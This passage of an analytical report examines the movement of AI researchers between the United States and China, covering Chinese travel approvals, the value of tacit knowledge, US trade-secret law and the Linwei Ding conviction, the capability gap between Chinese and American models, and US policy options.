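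This describes Order 841 fairly well, since its technology ground requires a breach. It fits the approval list less well, especially now that the list includes some spouses and children. Manus is also a problem for Dai's argument, because China forced an American company to give up a business based in Singapore. Beijing would answer that the people and technology had come from China.

The comparison with other powers is only partly right. The United States restricts visas for some Chinese researchers and controls technology that they might take home. But National Law Review notes that American export rules mainly regulate the transfer of technology, not the movement of people itself. Refusing entry to a foreigner also differs from preventing a citizen from leaving.

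Damien Ma of Carnegie China thinks that trying to control people is risky and that incentives are far more effective than force at keeping them. He also warns that China and the US would both lose a great deal if researchers stopped moving between them completely.

The timing supports Ma. The share of Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors working in China had already risen sharply by 2025, before the government began to require travel approval at private AI companies. These researchers stayed mostly because China offered better jobs or because the US had become less attractive. The advice of early 2025 could have contributed only at the end of that rise.

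Force might still work on a small number of people. If a company depends on five researchers who know how to train its largest model, stopping two of them from leaving could matter more to Beijing than slightly changing the national retention rate. But officials can't make someone who wants to be elsewhere do their best work, and colleagues who see this may leave before they become important enough to be listed.

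### Could the limits put people off returning?

Limits on leaving probably make some researchers more hesitant to return, but there is no good evidence of how many. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* warns scientists that going back to China can mean losing the freedom to leave. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* argues that the curbs may discourage people abroad from returning. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, but like the other two, it offers no data.

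The argument is strongest for the people China most wants. A researcher who wants to try ByteDance for two years and then decide whether to stay has much more to lose than one who is certain about settling in Shanghai, because success at ByteDance could put them on the list. The family rule may matter even more to someone whose children are still at school in California.

Not knowing whether they will be allowed to leave makes the move riskier for researchers. Some people reportedly learn that they can't leave only when they apply for a passport or reach the border. An employer such as Tencent can negotiate salary and stock but can't promise that the government will approve a trip abroad years later.

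The headhunters' figures can't be used to test this, because they cover the twelve months to April 2026, before Bloomberg reported the approval rule. The jump in placements does show that the 2025 travel advice didn't stop people from returning. At least one returnee was also able to leave again, as Wu Yi left Tsinghua for Meta in April 2026.

The headhunters could provide better evidence by recording why candidates refused offers before and after May 2026. Researchers could also compare Chinese citizens in American labs with former Chinese citizens who now hold US passports, because the exit-ban rules in Article 4 apply only to the first group. If those rules deter people from returning, returns among Chinese citizens should have fallen since September relative to those among naturalised Americans. The comparison would have to allow for age and visa status, because naturalised Americans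 have usually lived in the United States longer and no longer need a visa to stay.

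## What does the United States lose when a researcher leaves?

The United States loses the researcher's future work, and a Chinese company gains their experience. Most departures probably do little harm, because the American lab keeps its code, its chips and the rest of its staff, and can hire a replacement. But a few researchers matter far more, and nobody can reliably identify them in advance.

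### What a researcher can take to China

Much of what a researcher knows is already public. Tencent's engineers could read the ReAct paper without hiring Yao Shunyu, just as anyone at OpenAI can use DeepSeek's GRPO.

However, papers mostly describe what worked. They include much less about the ideas that failed or how a team kept thousands of chips running for weeks. This is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and find hard to write down.

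Suppose a company is training a large model on 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, or $480,000 a day. On day 20 the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, jumps when it should be falling. The cause could be a faulty chip, a bad batch of data or training steps that are too large. Each needs a different fix, and the team needs four days to find out whether a fix has worked.

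A team that has never seen this problem might find the right fix on its third try, after 12 days and $5.8 million. An engineer who recognises the pattern tries that fix first, which saves eight days and about $3.8 million.

Google's 2022 paper on the PaLM model reports about 20 sudden jumps in the model's error during training. Each time, the team restarted from a copy of the model saved shortly before the jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data. The same batches caused no jump when the team fed them to an earlier copy, so the data alone didn't cause the jumps. Anyone can now copy this fix, so knowing it is no longer a reason to hire someone from Google.

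An experienced researcher may also remember which ideas failed. If a team has 20 plausible changes to test, at five days each, the tests take 100 days. A new colleague who has already seen 12 of them fail can cut that to 40 days. But the advice could be wrong, since a method that failed on Google's chips and data might work at ByteDance.

Researchers know whom to hire, too, and may bring former colleagues with them, as Wu Yonghui may have done with Qiao Siyuan.

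| What the researcher has | Example | Can they use it at a Chinese company? |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | ReAct, GRPO | Yes, and so can everyone else |
| Practical judgement | Recognising why a training run is failing | Generally yes |
| Contacts | Former colleagues who might follow | Generally yes |
| Trade secrets | Unpublished code or chip designs | Not without the owner's permission |

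### What American law allows

California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, voids almost all non-compete agreements. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Google therefore can't make a researcher in California wait before joining a rival, whereas a Chinese employer can impose a wait of up to two years if it pays compensation.

Trade-secret law still applies after the researcher leaves. Under federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it. The owner can sue someone who takes or uses it without permission, and the government can prosecute deliberate theft. But under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court can't bar someone from taking a job. It can set conditions on the job only if there is evidence of threatened misuse, not just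 because of what the person knows.

The line between experience and trade secrets is unclear. Unpublished results that a researcher remembers in detail can be a trade secret, even if they show only that something doesn't work. The colleague who cut the tests from 20 to 8 might break the law by reciting Google's results, but probably not by relying on a general sense of what tends to fail. A court would struggle to tell which the colleague had done, especially if the conversation took place in Beijing.

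### The case of Linwei Ding

The prosecution of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding is a much clearer case because it involved copied documents. Ding came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, joined Google in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

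While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan. In one document, Zhisuan mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and said the company just needed to "replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said Ding didn't tell Google about either company and had an intern use his identification card so that he seemed to be at the office while he was in China.

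In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Espionage carries a maximum of 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for theft, and requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence of this, but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

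On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The prison term is far below the maximum but about twice the top of the standard range of zero to six months. Chhabria considered that range too low for what Ding had done.

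Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

In October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, and on the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and is trying to get the sanctions lifted, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Whoever is right, Chinese investors now have a reason to be careful about returnees who advertise a former employer's technology.

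Ding's crime was taking the documents, not looking for a job in China. If he had resigned in June 2022 and joined Rongshu with only his experience, a non-compete agreement couldn't have stopped him. He could also have told investors in general terms that he had worked on large computing systems. Nobody has publicly accused any of the four researchers in the Financial Times feature of a similar crime.

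Ding was also unusually easy to catch. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding had behaved more blatantly than people in other cases and had gone on a "marketing spree" in China. His case is therefore little help in estimating how often people take secrets quietly. The verdict also doesn't establish that any Chinese company used Google's files to train a better model.

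### How large is the loss?

The argument that the United States loses a lot depends on a few exceptional people. Sheehan and Zhuang describe the ten researchers in their sample who moved to China as unusually influential. One of them is Yang Zhilin, whose company, Moonshot AI, has raised more than a billion dollars. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is the highest-ranked Chinese model on a leading independent index. Yang alone could matter more to American competitors than the other nine combined.

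Wu Yonghui and Yao Shunyu, who each direct a large company's research, also count for far more than a typical returnee.

The United States still gets some of the benefit of Yang's work at Moonshot, even though he left. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that many US start-ups build on Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen because the models are good and cheap.

One argument that the loss is small is that most Chinese-origin researchers stay. They made up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. If 10 percent of them move to China over six years, as in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, the United States loses about 3.6 of every 100 top researchers, or 0.6 a year. Based on the NeurIPS data, the American pool appears to have roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so new arrivals and graduates have more than replaced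 those who left.

Most of the team that built DeepSeek's R1 had never studied or worked abroad. China would probably have strong language models even if none of its researchers had come home, though it might not have Kimi.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, adds that leading Chinese laboratories are small. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. Qian treats this as a weakness, but it also makes each person more important, since one recruit is 20 times as large a share of DeepSeek's staff as of Anthropic's. Qian goes too far in calling the flow of AI talent one-way, from China to the United States, since Yao, whom Qian mentions, moved from the United States to China.

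A shortage of chips probably limits Chinese laboratories more than a shortage of people does. Huawei's Ascend 950DT is due to perform 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50,000 trillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when it runs models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. By this measure, a company would need 25 Huawei chips to match one Nvidia chip. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

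Scarce chips can make some returnees more valuable. If an engineer cuts the computing needed for each training run by 20 percent, the company can do 25 percent more runs with the same chips. That would be an excellent result for one hire, but it would make up for very little of a 25-fold difference.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

In late November 2026, the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and a general category that includes knowledge and reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version on October 27, and 60 percent of it now depends on private questions or answers, which makes it harder for companies to prepare their models for the test.

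The best open model (one whose weights developers can download) trailed the leader by 3 points on the old version and by 12 on the new one, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Artificial Analysis counted Kimi as open, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Chinese models may be weaker at the newly added tasks, or their developers may have tuned them to public tests. The gap then grew to 18 points, mostly because Anthropic released a better model.

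Points don't convert directly into time. Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own index, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch estimate that puts the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months, and suggests it could grow to nine.

Returnees evidently haven't closed the gap, although it might be wider without them. Yao and Zhou Hao have also had little time to narrow it.

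The gap also affects how long a returnee's knowledge stays valuable. If Chinese companies are seven months behind, someone who leaves OpenAI may know techniques that a Chinese team would otherwise take that long to work out. After that, the researcher's general judgement matters more than their knowledge of particular methods.

Chinese companies can also learn from American models by distillation. Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October. If these defences work, hiring people from American laboratories could become more important to companies that have relied on distillation.

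### What could Washington do?

Sheehan and Zhuang recommend research grants and more certainty about visas for the best international students, as well as more investment in American high schools. Congress could provide much of that certainty by making permanent residence easier to get, for example by exempting AI researchers from the green card limits by country of birth. The best argument for this is that the United States keeps most of the Chinese researchers it attracts, so each additional student is likely to be a long-term gain.

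The change would probably keep more recent graduates in the country and attract more students, but prevent few departures among senior people.

Tighter limits on Chinese students would address a different worry, that American universities are training people who will build a rival's AI. That worry has become more reasonable now that, by The Economist's count, 28 percent of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees work in China.

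But broad limits on Chinese students would probably leave more researchers in China. Suppose 100 students would have taken degrees abroad and 28 of them would have gone home. If all 100 have to stay, China gets 100 researchers trained at home instead of 28 trained abroad. It would be worse off only if a foreign degree made each of the 28 more than 3.6 times as productive (100 ÷ 28). Some students would go to Britain or Singapore instead, which lowers that threshold. But the calculation also omits the US loss from turning away people who would have stayed. Limits on students with links to the Chinese military are easier to defend, because they affect fewer people and each of those people could do more harm.

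Stronger security inside the laboratories would address theft most directly. Ding was able to upload files for nearly a year and then download them to his own computer less than two weeks before he left Google. A company could restrict access to its most valuable code, block large transfers to personal accounts and check unusual use of identification cards. These measures would protect trade secrets whether the thief planned to work in Shenzhen or for a competitor nearby.

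Security measures can't stop researchers from taking their practical judgement abroad, and they slow research if they make it hard for colleagues to share results. Rules that apply to everyone should have little effect on departures, but extra checks on Chinese-born staff could revive the suspicion of the China Initiative years and drive out people who have done nothing wrong.

Other people would let researchers move freely between the two countries because both gain from it. American companies, for example, rely on residual networks, which Kaiming He and colleagues developed in Beijing. Researchers who move also carry useful methods in both directions. The main objection is that the gains may be unequal, particularly if the work has military uses. A method that helps both countries can also still narrow an American lead.

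Letting researchers move freely would require both governments to change their policies. Without the American green card queue and China's travel approvals, more researchers might well return to China, because trying a job there would be less risky. More would probably also leave China for America, including some whom Beijing now tries to keep at home.
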